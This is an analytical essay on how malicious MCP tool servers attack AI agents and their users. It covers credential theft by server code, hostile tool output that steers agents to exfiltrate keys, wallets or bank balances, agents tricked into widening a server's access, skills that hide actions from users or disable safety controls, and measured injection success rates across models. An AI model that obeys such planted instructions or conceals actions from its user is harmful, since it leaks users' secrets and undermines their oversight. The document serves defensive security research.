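A package can do harm before the server first starts. Package managers, the programs that download and install software, can run setup scripts supplied by a package's author. Many servers have no separate installation step, because a launcher such as npx downloads and runs a package with a single command. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% of them told readers to run npx on code taken directly from GitHub, without an integrity check. Such a check compares the download with a fingerprint of the expected code, so it would reveal tampering with an honest author's package but not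 malicious code written by the package's own author.

The configuration block that the user copies can give the server extra access. It contains the command that starts the server and may also set its arguments, environment variables and working directory. Zhao and colleagues give an example that uses Docker, a program that runs software in containers, which normally can access only their own files. Its settings make the machine's entire file system available inside the container, with administrator-level rights. The server would then have more access than if the host had launched it as an ordinary program, though a user who thinks of Docker as a safety measure might find the block reassuring.

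Start-up code loads the libraries a server needs, prepares its settings and opens the connection to the host. If the version server's author puts the theft here, the code can steal the tokens before the host asks for the list of tools, even if the developer opened the assistant only to reread an old conversation. Turning off the server's tools in a menu would not help if the host still started the process. Under start-up, Zhao and colleagues also list "endpoint exposure", in which the server opens an address where other programs can reach it. Model Context Protocol likewise warns that other processes on the user's machine may be able to reach a local server.

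An attacker whose code waits for a tool call learns more, because the call reveals what the agent is working on. The delay also hides the attack from anyone who tests a server by starting it and watching its network traffic for a minute. The process keeps running between calls, so it can wait for a token that the developer saves later in the day. Zhao and colleagues' category for tool code includes running malicious code, using resources without authorization, and abusing "sampling", a feature through which a server requests generated text from the host's model. Sampling abuse therefore does involve the model.

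Malware usually has to set itself to run again after a reboot, for instance by adding itself to the programs that start at login, and security software monitors such changes. A malicious server does not need to do this because the host relaunches it automatically. Deleting the server's entry from the configuration stops the relaunches but does not remove any other program the server may have installed.

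After an automatic update, a server may run code that the developer never inspected. A host could ask for approval again when something changes, but only if it had recorded what the user approved. Belt reports in *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass* that the coding agent Claude Code stored only the names of approved servers. Someone could replace the command behind an approved name with a different program, and Claude Code would not ask again.

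Anthropic closed Belt's report as outside its threat model. That is arguably reasonable, because whoever replaces the command must already be able to edit the user's configuration. But a malicious local server may have that ability and could use it to run under the name of a server the user trusts. Checking the command would still not catch a silent update, because the update changes only the package that the command downloads.

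### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, the company Koi Security disclosed that postmark-mcp, a server package people had installed to let agents send email through the Postmark service, had become malicious. Postmark had not published the package. Earlier versions sent email as expected, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every message to an address the package's developer controlled.

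This attack did need the agent to call a tool, but nothing in the call or the reply looked wrong. The agent asked the server to send an email, the server sent it, and the confirmation was true. The process didn't need to read private files because the agent passed it each message as an argument, so restricting its disk access wouldn't have helped. Limiting its connections to Postmark wouldn't have helped either, because the copies were sent through Postmark. A remote server could have done the same thing.

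The package stole messages rather than tokens, but stolen email can also give an attacker access to accounts, since it often contains password-reset links and sometimes passwords. The case also shows that a hostile update needs little code. A developer who had reviewed the fifteenth version and trusted the author would have had to read the sixteenth just as closely to catch the change.

### Where users keep the tokens

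Many servers receive tokens from the user as a normal part of their work. A server that reads a company's private code, for example, needs a token for the site that stores it. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a report from the security company Astrix, estimates how common this is. Skverer's team collected 5,205 code repositories from GitHub and had a language model read each one's README file, which explains how to install and use the software. About 30% of the repositories did not contain real servers.

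About 88% of the servers required credentials. Roughly 53% used static credentials (API keys and personal access tokens), which tend to keep working until someone revokes them. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard method for giving an application limited access to an account without the user's password. The language model could not classify the credentials of another 26.4%. For API keys, 79% of servers read them from environment variables.

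These figures describe the instructions in README files, and Skverer cautions that the language model probably classified servers inaccurately on the yes-or-no question behind the 88%. The sample also favoured popular repositories, and Astrix sells products for managing credentials. The finding that static keys are far more common than OAuth is more reliable, because static keys would still lead by 53% to 35% even if every unclassified server used OAuth.

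Many services don't support OAuth, as Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out, so the servers that connect to them need a long-lived key. The user often puts that key in a configuration file that the host manages, and one file can contain the keys for several servers. The version server needs no key of its own, but if it can read that file, its author gets the keys for the developer's code repositories, databases and anything else the agent uses. Giving each server only the key it needs may therefore not stop the other servers from reading that key.

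Astrix released a tool that addresses this sharing by keeping keys in a separate encrypted store. When a server launches, the tool fetches the key that server needs and puts it in the server's environment variables. The version server would then find no keys in the configuration file, but it could still get them from the store if it could use the developer's login. The tool also can't stop a server from misusing its own key. An email server must be able to use its email key, so a malicious one can copy the key however it is delivered.

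Replacing keys often would shorten the time a stolen key works, but it would do little while the malicious server remains installed, because the host gives the server each new key.

### Who is responsible for a hostile process

MCP's maintainers do not consider a local server's privileges a flaw in the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious server connected over stdio "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that this connection "is not a sandbox", meaning it does not restrict which files or network addresses the process can reach. People who want to limit a local server's privileges have to do so themselves.

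The maintainers apply the same reasoning to bug reports. If a report shows that one end of a stdio connection can crash or overload the other, they treat it as an ordinary bug rather than a security problem, unless a remote server could exploit the same code or the bug lets a process escape from a sandbox.

For a server that the user chose to run, this position is hard to fault. The protocol governs messages between two programs, and a program can open a file without sending a message, so no change to the message format could prevent the theft. The host's developers could choose to start the server inside a sandbox, but the connection itself does not provide one. Even so, users who paste a few lines into a configuration file may not feel that they are giving a stranger's program access to everything in their account.

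A related dispute is over who gets to choose the command that starts a local server. An application passes this command to the MCP development kit, which runs it. In April 2026, the security company OX Security called this design a systemic flaw, while Anthropic called it expected behaviour.

The danger arises when an application accepts the launch command from an outsider. Suppose a company's website lets customers connect their own tool servers through a form with a field for that command. A customer could enter any command, and the company's computer would run it. An attacker would not need to write a malicious server or persuade anyone to install one.

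The maintainers' argument about stdio servers applies only if someone with the right to decide has chosen to run the program, and nobody at the company made that choice. Anthropic's view has a different justification, which is that a function for starting programs has to start the program it receives, and only the application has the information about where the command came from. But if many developers make the same mistake with the same function, a safer default in the development kit could protect more people than warning each developer separately.

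Neither answer would protect the developer with the version server, who chose the command personally. Even if the development kit ran only commands from an approved list, that list would almost certainly have to include npx, because so many servers rely on it. npx would then download and run the malicious package.

### What a remote server can obtain

The operator of a remote server starts with much less: the arguments of each call and any token the user has granted for that service. If other services accept the same token without checking whether it was issued for them, a hostile operator can use it there too. The Model Context Protocol therefore forbids servers to accept tokens issued for other services. A hostile operator can ignore this rule, but services that follow it will reject the stolen token.

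A remote server can also try to make the client fetch things for it. When a server requires a login, the client fetches several web addresses that the server supplies. A hostile server can supply the address of a machine on the user's private network that the attacker can't reach from outside. If the client runs on a cloud machine, the server can supply the address of the internal service that issues temporary credentials to programs on that machine. The attacker still has to get the response back, which may happen if the client includes it in an error report to the server. MCP's guidance recommends that clients block requests to private addresses, including when a harmless-looking address redirects to one.

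A similar weakness appeared in the check that clients run on the format of structured results. The schema for a tool's output can refer to definitions stored elsewhere, and according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package*, affected versions of the official Python development kit followed these references to any location. A server could make the client request a web address or read a file on the client's disk. Making the client read a file gives an attacker less than running a process on the client's machine, because the attacker still needs a way to obtain the file's contents.

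Some flaws in clients have let remote servers run commands on the user's machine. As Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* explains, a desktop client opens the login page in a browser by passing the page's address to the operating system. If the client does not check the address first, a hostile server can supply one that the operating system treats partly as a command. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a flaw of this type in mcp-remote, a client package, and reports that it affected hundreds of thousands of developer environments.

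Shen and colleagues present the mcp-remote flaw as a real-world incident, but the record they cite is a vulnerability disclosure, which shows that an attack was possible, not that anyone carried one out. An update can remove such a flaw completely because a client has no legitimate need to run a command hidden in a web address. A local server's privileges are harder to remove because many servers need some of them to work.

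### The login flaw of September 2026

A flaw in the official Python development kit let hostile remote servers obtain login secrets without running any code on the user's machine. It affected applications that used the kit to log in through OAuth. In an ordinary OAuth login, the user signs in on the page of a login service, such as Google's, and the service gives the application a one-time code. The application sends this code to the service's token endpoint, a separate address, and receives a token in return. It also sends a one-time proof key, which shows that the same application began the login, and it may send a client secret, which works like a password for the application.

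The application gets the login service's address from the MCP server. With affected versions of the kit, a hostile server could direct the user to the genuine login page but give its own address as the token endpoint. The user would sign in on the real page and see nothing wrong. The application would then send the code, the client secret and the proof key to the attacker. A stolen code is normally useless without the proof key, but here the attacker would receive both.

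According to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), the security firm Cycode reported the flaw and demonstrated the whole attack in a test, using the captured secrets to get a valid token with all the application's permissions. The client secret is the more lasting loss because it works until someone changes it.

The kit also has login components for programs that run unattended, and the attack works on two of these without anyone signing in. The flaw's severity score is 7.5 out of 10 for the unattended components and 6.5 for the interactive one. Local stdio connections and applications that attached their own tokens were not vulnerable.

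Belt described what appears to be the same weakness before a fix existed. The relevant OAuth standard requires a client to check that the login details it receives name the service it queried, and the kit skipped this check. Belt says Anthropic confirmed the analysis and closed the report as a duplicate of a known problem. Belt's test server captured the secrets but also used the attacker's address for the login page. Cycode's test is stronger evidence of the danger because it also exchanged the secrets for a working token.

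Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 of the kit contain the fix. For the two unattended components, however, "upgrading changes nothing" until the developer also specifies which login service the credentials belong to, according to the maintainers' advisory, as quoted by The Hacker News. Version 1.30.0 warns about this, but Python hides the warning by default, so a developer could update and remain exposed without knowing it. Anyone whose application may already have connected to a hostile server also needs to change the client secret and revoke the application's tokens, because updating doesn't invalidate secrets the attacker already has.

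## What the output and the process achieve together

A sceptic could object that a local server gains nothing by steering the agent. Its code already runs as the user, so it can read other servers' tokens and use them to log in to the same services. It can also read the conversations that many hosts save on disk. The server's author therefore has little reason to rely on a false error message that the model might not act on.

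The objection holds for most secrets in plain files, but the process and the agent can reach different things. The process can reach the user's files, environment variables and network connection. The agent can reach the conversation, the other connected servers and the services those servers are logged in to, and it has the user's approval for what it does.

The agent can use some logins that the process can't reach. The operating system's password store may protect them, or the company that makes the host may keep them on its own machines. In either case, the agent can request a customer record or send an email without having the token, because other software handles the login.

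The user's approval is even harder to get through the process alone. If the version server's code changed a line in the project's list of required libraries, the developer would later find an edit that nobody had asked for. If the agent changes the same line to fix the build, the developer has a reason for the edit and will probably accept it. Zhao and colleagues write that a malicious server can target the machine it runs on, the model or the human user. Code alone can compromise the machine, but a server normally needs text to influence the model or the user.

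### How a server differs from a malicious package

In Huang and colleagues' dual-channel threat model, a server's author can combine harmful code and hostile text so that each makes the other more effective. The text channel includes tool descriptions, parameter lists and resources as well as tool output. It excludes the ready-made prompts that some servers offer, because the user or the host decides whether to use them.

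Malicious code like that in these tool servers is an old threat. *MalSkillBench* (2026) covers agent skills, packages of written instructions and helper scripts that an agent can use. One malicious skill posed as a calculator. It contained the same code as a malicious package from PyPI, the public index of Python software, with only the attacker's address changed. The code opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The threat from text is new because an ordinary package's description hardly affects what the program does.

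Huang and colleagues note that an ordinary malicious package follows steps its developer wrote in advance, whereas an agent decides as it goes which tool to call next. Hostile text in one part of a server can therefore set off harmful code in another part, even though nothing in the program connects the two. They also note that a server with no harmful code can still do harm if its text gets the agent to misuse the host's own tools for opening files and running commands.

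Shen and colleagues argue that compromising a traditional application affects only that application, while compromising a server affects every agent that connects to it. This understates what ordinary malware can do, because a malicious package running under the user's account can read the same files as a malicious local server. The contrast is more accurate for remote servers, where one operator can send hostile text to every connected agent.

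### Influence paths

Huang and colleagues describe an attack by its influence path, which covers where the hostile text enters, which of the model's steps it affects, and where the harmful act happens.

Text in a tool's description or parameter list affects the model's first step, when it picks a tool and fills in the arguments. Text in a tool's output affects the next step, after the model reads the result. The harmful act can then happen in a tool built into the host, in the code of a server's tool, or in the code that supplies a resource.

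Huang and colleagues found a real server, mcp-server-todo, that shows all three parts of a path. It posed as an online to-do service. When an agent listed the user's tasks, the reply included an instruction to call the tool for adding tasks, supposedly to diagnose a system error. That tool's code searched the machine for cryptocurrency wallet files and sent their contents to the attacker. The hostile text entered through the listing tool's output and affected the model's next call, and the adding tool's code carried out the theft.

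With a limit of two tools and two model steps, Huang and colleagues counted 26 feasible paths. They reduced these to 16 by merging paths that differed only in whether the text was in a tool's description or its parameter list. Four of the 16 affect only the first model step, four affect only the second, and six affect both. The other two involve no steering, because the agent triggers the harmful code by using the tools normally. Huang and colleagues argue that longer chains would only repeat the same kinds of step, and that each extra step gives the attack another chance to fail.

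A false fact can also follow an influence path. The version server's false answer, "4.5", enters through tool output, affects the model's next step, and does harm when the host's command tool installs the vulnerable release. Huang and colleagues excluded misinformation and attacks that pass through a second server, so their paths cover only part of what a server's author can do with output.

### Four ways one channel helps the other

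The process can learn local details that make a false output believable. A remote version server receives little more than the library name from the agent. A local one can open the project, see which release it uses and what its other libraries require, and pick a release that has the flaw but will still compile. It can also build a false error around a settings file that really exists, or behave normally if the project isn't worth attacking. Huang and colleagues designed their test servers to work across hosts and models, so their results do not show how much this tailoring would help.

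The output can also get the agent to deliver data that the process could not reach by itself. Kosman's calculator obtained a private key this way, and Croce and South (2025), in *Trivial Trojans*, obtained a bank balance. They added fewer than 25 lines of code to a sample weather server and connected it to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat program, alongside a server for the British bank Monzo. The weather server could not query the bank's server, so it offered a ready-made prompt for "personalized weather advice", with instructions for the agent to look up the user's balance and pass it to one of the weather server's tools. That tool's code sent the balance of £1,469.36, the user's location and the time to a public web address.

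The demonstration is weaker evidence than it may look. The hostile text came from a prompt that the user had selected, not from tool output. Claude Desktop asked for approval before every call, and one of the researchers, acting as the user, approved them. The weather server also ran on the same machine as the bank's server, so the weather server's code might have been able to copy the bank token without the agent.

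The agent matters more when the data is on someone else's machines. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of a product manager whose agent is connected to issue trackers, email, customer support and a data warehouse. An attacker who can get text into any of these may be able to use the agent to reach the others. *Mind Your Server* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools and found 1,062 (8.7%) that an attacker could use to get planted text to an agent, collect private data or send it out. In its main example, none of the servers is malicious. The agent reads a hostile social media post with one server's tool, opens a configuration file with another's, and emails the contents to the attacker with a third's.

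A malicious server can lead the agent to widen the server's access. Suppose the developer runs the version server in a container that cannot see the project. The server returns an error saying that it needs to read the project's list of libraries, and that adding a line to the configuration file will fix this. If the agent edits that file, or persuades the developer to edit it, the host will give the server wider access at the next launch. Like Kosman's false errors, the request would look like a repair, and it would arrive long after the developer had reviewed the installation instructions.

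Huang and colleagues did not test that exact trick, but some of their attacks plant a login key or open another way to run commands later. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) also reports a few skills that disable safety controls.

A normal-looking answer can hide what the process did, even when it does not steer the agent. For example, the version server can copy the developer's tokens and still return the correct version number. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. When run, 115 of these did something that a reader could not have inferred from their public description. Some malicious skills also contained instructions to keep information from the user or suppress security warnings, so their text helped conceal the attack.

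Splitting an attack between text and code can also hide it from the model. In some of Huang and colleagues' test servers, the text only gets the model to add the path of a private file to a tool's arguments. The tool's code then recognizes the path and carries out the theft. These attacks generally succeeded more often than those that relied on the model to do the harmful part itself.

### The running example from start to finish

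In this trace, the version server runs unconfined and its author uses both channels. The library's newest release is 4.9, and 4.5 has the flaw.

| Step | Who performs it | What the user sees | Which log could record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The version server starts | Host | Perhaps its name in a list of connected servers | Host's log; operating system's process log |
| 2. The server's code reads the developer's tokens and the project's list of libraries | Server process | Nothing | File-access log, if someone has turned it on |
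| 3. The developer asks for a working build | Developer | The request | Conversation history |
| 4. The agent calls the version tool | Model chooses; host sends the call | Perhaps an approval prompt with the library's name | Host's record of tool calls |
| 5. The server's code sends the tokens to the attacker | Server process | Nothing, unless a firewall asks about the connection | Network log, which would have the address but usually not the encrypted contents |
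| 6. The server returns "4.5" | Server process | Perhaps the version number in a panel of tool results | Host's record of tool calls |
| 7. The agent puts 4.5 in the project's list and installs it | Agent, with the host's built-in tools | A one-line edit and an install command, perhaps with a prompt for each | Version control; command history |
| 8. The agent runs the build and reports success | Agent | A working build | Build log; conversation history |
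| 9. The attacker exploits the flaw in the finished program | Attacker | Nothing until the damage appears | Logs of the machine that runs the program |

The server's code reads the tokens at start-up but doesn't send them until the tool call, when the developer expects the server to connect to the internet.

No single log covers both halves of the attack. The host can record steps 4, 6, 7 and 8, which all look like ordinary work on a build. Only the operating system or a network monitor can record the theft itself, in steps 2 and 5. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) correctly describes the host as the last programmable point of control before a tool call, but a server can open a file without a tool call. When Liu and colleagues tested suspicious skills, they recorded network traffic, system calls and file access, and planted fake keys to see whether a skill would send them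 out. Few developers keep such detailed records on a laptop.

The two channels also do different damage. A developer who discovers the theft can remove the server and replace the stolen tokens. But release 4.5 would remain in the project, on colleagues' machines and in the finished program, where its flaw could let the attacker into systems that the stolen tokens didn't open. The server's code could have made the same edit itself, but the agent's edit came with a plausible reason, and the developer may have approved it.

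### When the objection is right

How useful each channel is to an attacker depends on how well the user has protected the other. In the table below, a confined process can read only its own files and connect only to the package index. An agent that is hard to steer refuses instructions in tool output and does not hand over secrets, but it may still believe a plausible version number because it called the tool to get one.

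| | Agent easily steered | Agent hard to steer |
|---|---|---|
| **Process not confined** | The process steals tokens and files. The agent also gives the attacker the use of other services and makes harmful changes that the user approves. | The process still steals tokens and files, and the attacker can log in with them. A false version number may still put a vulnerable library in the project. |
| **Process confined** | The process cannot open private files, but the agent can open them and pass on their contents. It can also misuse other services or widen the server's access. | The server sees what the agent sends in each call and can still return a false version number. |

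The objection is largely right about theft by an unconfined process. In Huang and colleagues' tests, harmful code succeeded in every trial without any steering, whereas a model sometimes ignored hostile text. Steering can even hurt the attacker by leaving a strange instruction in the host's records for someone to find.

Both malicious servers that Huang and colleagues found in use fit this pattern. One of them, mcp-pdftool-plus, opened a reverse shell from the code of its PDF-reading tool and did not steer the agent. The to-do server did steer the agent, but this gave it no additional access, because the code of its listing tool could have searched for the wallet files directly. The false system error may have made the second call look like a repair.

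The objection fails when the server is confined or remote. The server's author then needs the agent to reach the user's private files, so a sandbox around the server protects those files only if the agent also refuses to fetch them. The objection also fails for attacks that aim to get a change accepted by the user, such as the vulnerable library, because an attacker can't use stolen tokens to get the user's approval.

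Attackers seem to have rarely combined the two channels so far, at least in skills. Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues studied, 110 downloaded and ran outside code without trying to override the agent's instructions, 16 tried to override instructions without running outside code, and only eight did both. One actor was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills, so the counts partly reflect a single attacker's habits. They also count only attempts to override instructions as steering, and leave out subtler manipulation of the agent's behaviour, which was the second most common technique in the set, with 119 instances.

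Skills also differ from tool servers in that they normally run on the user's machine with the user's full privileges, so their authors had little need for the agent's help to steal a token. The counts are therefore weak evidence of what attackers would do if users confined the code.

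## How often the attacks succeed in tests

Researchers test these attacks by building hostile servers, connecting them to hosts and measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of runs in which a server achieved its goal. Each team sets its own goals, so a high rate may mean that a model leaked a private key, or only that it repeated a false sentence.

### One server for each kind of attack

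Zhao and colleagues built twelve servers, one for each category in their list of attacks, and installed them one at a time. They used three hosts: Claude Desktop, Cursor, and a plain host they built with the open-source framework fast-agent. They tested ten pairings of these hosts with five models (GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and ran each server 15 times in every pairing that supported it.

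The server with harmful code in its tool succeeded in all 150 runs, and so did the server with harmful tool output. The hosts neither checked the code nor filtered the output, and every model passed the malicious content on to the user.

The output attack counted as successful if it got the model to relay something. That is enough to deliver a phishing link or a false stock tip, but a flight tool meant to get a hotel booked also needs the agent to call another tool. Only one server represented the whole category, so the 100% does not show how often models would make that extra call.

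Text injected through a resource, the kind of data a server offers for the conversation, succeeded 67.8% of the time on average across six pairings of model and application, none with Cursor. The rate ranged from 0% for o3 in fast-agent to 100% for GPT-4o in the same application. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attack worked in 13.3% of runs in fast-agent and in all runs in Claude Desktop. Zhao and colleagues attribute this difference to how each application gives the resource to the model. Claude Desktop provides it as a text file, while fast-agent inserts it into the user's own input. The model followed the text less often in the user's input, where one might expect it to carry more weight.

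All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released several newer generations, so the steering rates are a poor guide to current models. The rate for harmful code is still more relevant because it never depended on the model's judgment.

### What the model has to do itself

Huang and colleagues built 114 servers by combining 19 influence paths with six goals: stealing data, opening a reverse shell, downloading and running a program, encrypting files for ransom, sabotage, and planting a backdoor. They ran each server five times in each of seven pairings of host and model. Each figure in the table below covers one influence path in one pairing, for a total of 30 runs. In each run, the tester typed an ordinary request, such as booking a flight, and did nothing further.

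The table compares three of the paths. In the column for the server's second tool, one tool's output gets the model to call another tool on the same server, and that tool's code does the harm. In the column for built-in tools, the output gets the model to do the harm itself with the host's file and command tools. In the last column, the harmful code is in a tool that the user's request already calls for, and no text steers the model.

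| Host and model | Output leads to the server's second tool | Output leads to the host's built-in tools | Server code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Gemini 3.0 | 100% | 53.3% | 100% |
| Cursor, DeepSeek 3.1 | 93.3% | 63.3% | 100% |
| Cursor, GPT-5 | 80.0% | 3.3% | 100% |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 100% | 60.0% | 100% |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Claude Desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 13.3% | 0% | 100% |
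| Claude Desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 0% | 100% |

The contrast is clearest with GPT-5 in Cursor. Hostile output got it to misuse a built-in tool in 1 of 30 runs, but to trigger the server's second tool in 24. In both cases the hostile text reached the model as the result of a tool call. But the model has to write the harmful command itself when it uses a built-in tool, whereas the second tool's code carries out the harmful step where the model can't see it.

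GPT-5 followed instructions in tool output most of the time when the next step looked harmless. Its low rate of 3.3% therefore reflects how well it recognizes a harmful act, rather than a tendency to ignore instructions. A server's author can keep the model from recognizing the act by moving it into code.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Desktop has the same pattern, at 70.0%, 0% and 100%. Huang and colleagues credit the zero to security measures in the host. Claude Desktop is also a chat program, so there may have been less for the output to misuse than in Cursor, a code editor that routinely runs commands. Zero successes in 30 runs would also be unsurprising if the true rate were 5%.

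Attacks that split the work between text and code are not always effective. The body of the paper gives success rates of 66.7% to 100% for them, but its results table includes a rate of 13.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.0 in Claude Desktop.

Huang and colleagues also compared instructions in a tool's output with instructions in its description. When the instructions targeted Cursor's built-in tools, those in descriptions succeeded in about 53% of runs and those in output in about 39%. For GPT-5, the rate was 40.0% with descriptions and 3.3% with output. The researchers suggest that a model has to rely on the description to learn what the tool is, but can treat output as outside data and examine it more critically.

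The results for DeepSeek 3.1 leaned slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers read its responses and found that it ignored planted instructions that came with a genuine result, but tended to believe output that contained only the instructions. Kosman's false errors were of the second kind, since the calculator returned no sum until it received the key.

### Longer chains

An attack could use more steps, with one tool's output leading the model to a second tool and that tool's output leading it to a third. Huang and colleagues tested whether longer attacks help the attacker by adding another tool call and model decision to each of three paths that already steer the model twice. They tested data theft and sabotage on all five models in Cursor, again with five runs each.

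The average success rate fell from 68.7% to 58.0%. The paper concludes that longer chains consistently succeed less often, which is true of the averages for all three paths but not of the individual results. Across the 30 pairs of figures, the rate fell in 13, stayed the same in 16, and rose in one, where GPT-5's rate for sabotage on one path went from 60% to 80%. A single run changes any of these figures by 20 points, so the rise and some of the falls may be due to chance.

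More than half of the fall came from the path that ends in a built-in tool, where the average dropped from 34% to 16%. The two paths that end in the server's own code dropped from 88% to 80% and from 84% to 78%. Extra steps eliminated less than a tenth of the successes when the model never had to do the harmful part, and about half when it did. None of the three averages rose, so an attacker has no reason to add steps that serve no other purpose.

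### The same model in another host

A newer model is not safer in every host. In Cursor, hostile output got Claude Sonnet 4.0 to misuse built-in tools in 60.0% of runs and Sonnet 4.5 in 16.7%. In Claude Desktop, output directing the model to the server's second tool worked on Sonnet 4.0 in 13.3% of runs and on Sonnet 4.5 in 70.0%. Huang and colleagues infer that the result depends on how the host and the model work together.

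Zhao and colleagues tested whether the system prompt, the standing instructions that a host gives its model, helps explain why an attack succeeds in one host and fails in another. Malicious instructions in a tool description succeeded against GPT-4o in every run in fast-agent and in none in Cursor. When the researchers gave fast-agent a copy of Cursor's system prompt, the success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%, or one run in 15. The prompt did not protect every model, since the same attack succeeded every time against Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 in Cursor itself.

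The Hacker News (2026) reported in August that GhostSplice, a technique that divides a request into parts, raised models' average compliance from 42% to 82%, and that results for one model differed by host.

The type of task also matters. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test without extra safeguards. When it operated a graphical interface, an attacker with 200 attempts had a 78.6% chance of success.

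### Newer models

*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models against 25 kinds of attack on MCP systems, with five versions of each attack and three runs of each version. It kept the rest of the agent the same to try to isolate the model's effect on the results. Attacks that put malicious content in tool responses succeeded in 61.5% of runs on average. The rate was 20% for both Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 46.7% for GPT-5.5, and 100% for Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3.

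A low rate may reflect limited ability rather than good judgment. A version of Llama 3.2 small enough to run on one workstation also scored 20%. Small models often fail at ordinary multi-step tasks, and an attack may require several steps too.

Two other attacks in the set are relevant to hostile servers. One used a server that impersonated a legitimate one, and it succeeded in 94.8% of runs on average and in every run against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The other returned made-up results from a validation check and succeeded in only 26.7% of runs, and never against GPT-5.5. That low rate is encouraging because, of the 25 attacks, this one most resembles supplying a false fact. But a model may have more reason to doubt a forged security check than an ordinary version number.

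Some developers publish injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives results on a benchmark that the company built with the security firm Gray Swan, British and American government institutes, and other developers. People competed to find text that would make agents leak data, destroy it, compromise a system or move money, and the benchmark contains 1,130 of their attacks that transferred well between models. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

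Anthropic's models, at least, have become much more resistant to these attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 web-browsing scenarios.

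OpenAI's own test of GPT-5.6 produced different results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that hidden instructions succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against the Sol version, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. Luna is the safest of the three in OpenAI's test but the least safe on Gray Swan, so a company choosing a model by its injection rate could pick Luna or Sol, depending on which results it read.

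### How far these results apply to a hostile server

The developers' tests mostly simulate an outsider who plants text where an agent will find it. In Gray Swan's test for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, the hostile text had to be somewhere any malicious person could reasonably reach. A malicious server's author can put hostile text directly in the server's output, and also controls the tool descriptions and the code.

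The Gray Swan attacks on Opus 5 were designed to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, so their results compare best with the built-in tools column in the table above. GPT-5 already scored 3.3% in that column, while it triggered the server's second tool in 80.0% of runs. The 0.2% rate for Opus 5 is therefore good evidence that it rarely follows instructions in a tool result to carry out a theft, but much weaker evidence that it would refuse a harmless-looking call to a tool with hostile code. Huang and colleagues have published their servers, so someone could settle this by testing newer models against them.

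Better models also can't prevent harm that doesn't depend on their decisions. Birhan and colleagues tested an attack that redirects a connection without the model seeing anything, and it succeeded every time against all nine models. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which covers tools that web pages offer to agents, compared two older models with three newer ones. The average success rate of one attack that relied on the wording of a tool's description fell from 35% on the older models to 17% on the newer ones, but the rate for an attack that relied only on the tool being present stayed at 100%.

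False facts are a larger gap. Anthropic's injection tests cover malicious instructions, not false answers such as the version server's "4.5".

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) gives some idea of the difference, although it tested documents rather than tool output. Researchers planted hostile text in documents that models used to prepare compliance records. GPT-4o obeyed text that tried to override its instructions in 30% of trials, but accepted falsified data in all of them. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted much better, and four kinds of attack succeeded against it in 0% to 5% of trials. The average over all kinds was 10.7%, so at least one other kind must have succeeded far more often, probably falsified data.

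The number of attempts matters more for a server than for most attackers. Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking and no added safeguards, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Turning on Anthropic's filters for tool results reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack to four.

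Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and risk detection with each attempt. A hostile server's author is less limited, because agents call the server repeatedly and each call reveals something about the task. But the author usually can't see why the model refused, and a strange result may alert the user.

Shade had also trained on earlier models, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. *RAISED* (2026), a study of training against injected instructions, tested an attacker that learns from its results, but the attacker never received a useful signal to learn from. The study therefore does not count the attacker's failure as evidence of robustness, and it limits its claims to attacks fixed in advance.

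### From a laboratory rate to risk in use

All of these tests start with the hostile server already connected. Birhan and colleagues point out that their figures measure susceptibility after an attack has arrived, and that real danger also depends on how common attacks are, what access they need and what they cost. Even a very low success rate can yield stolen tokens if enough people install the server. If 10,000 developers installed the version server and it made one attempt on each of them at the 0.2% rate for Opus 5, about 20 attempts would succeed. That would be enough for an attacker who wants some tokens but has no particular victim in mind.

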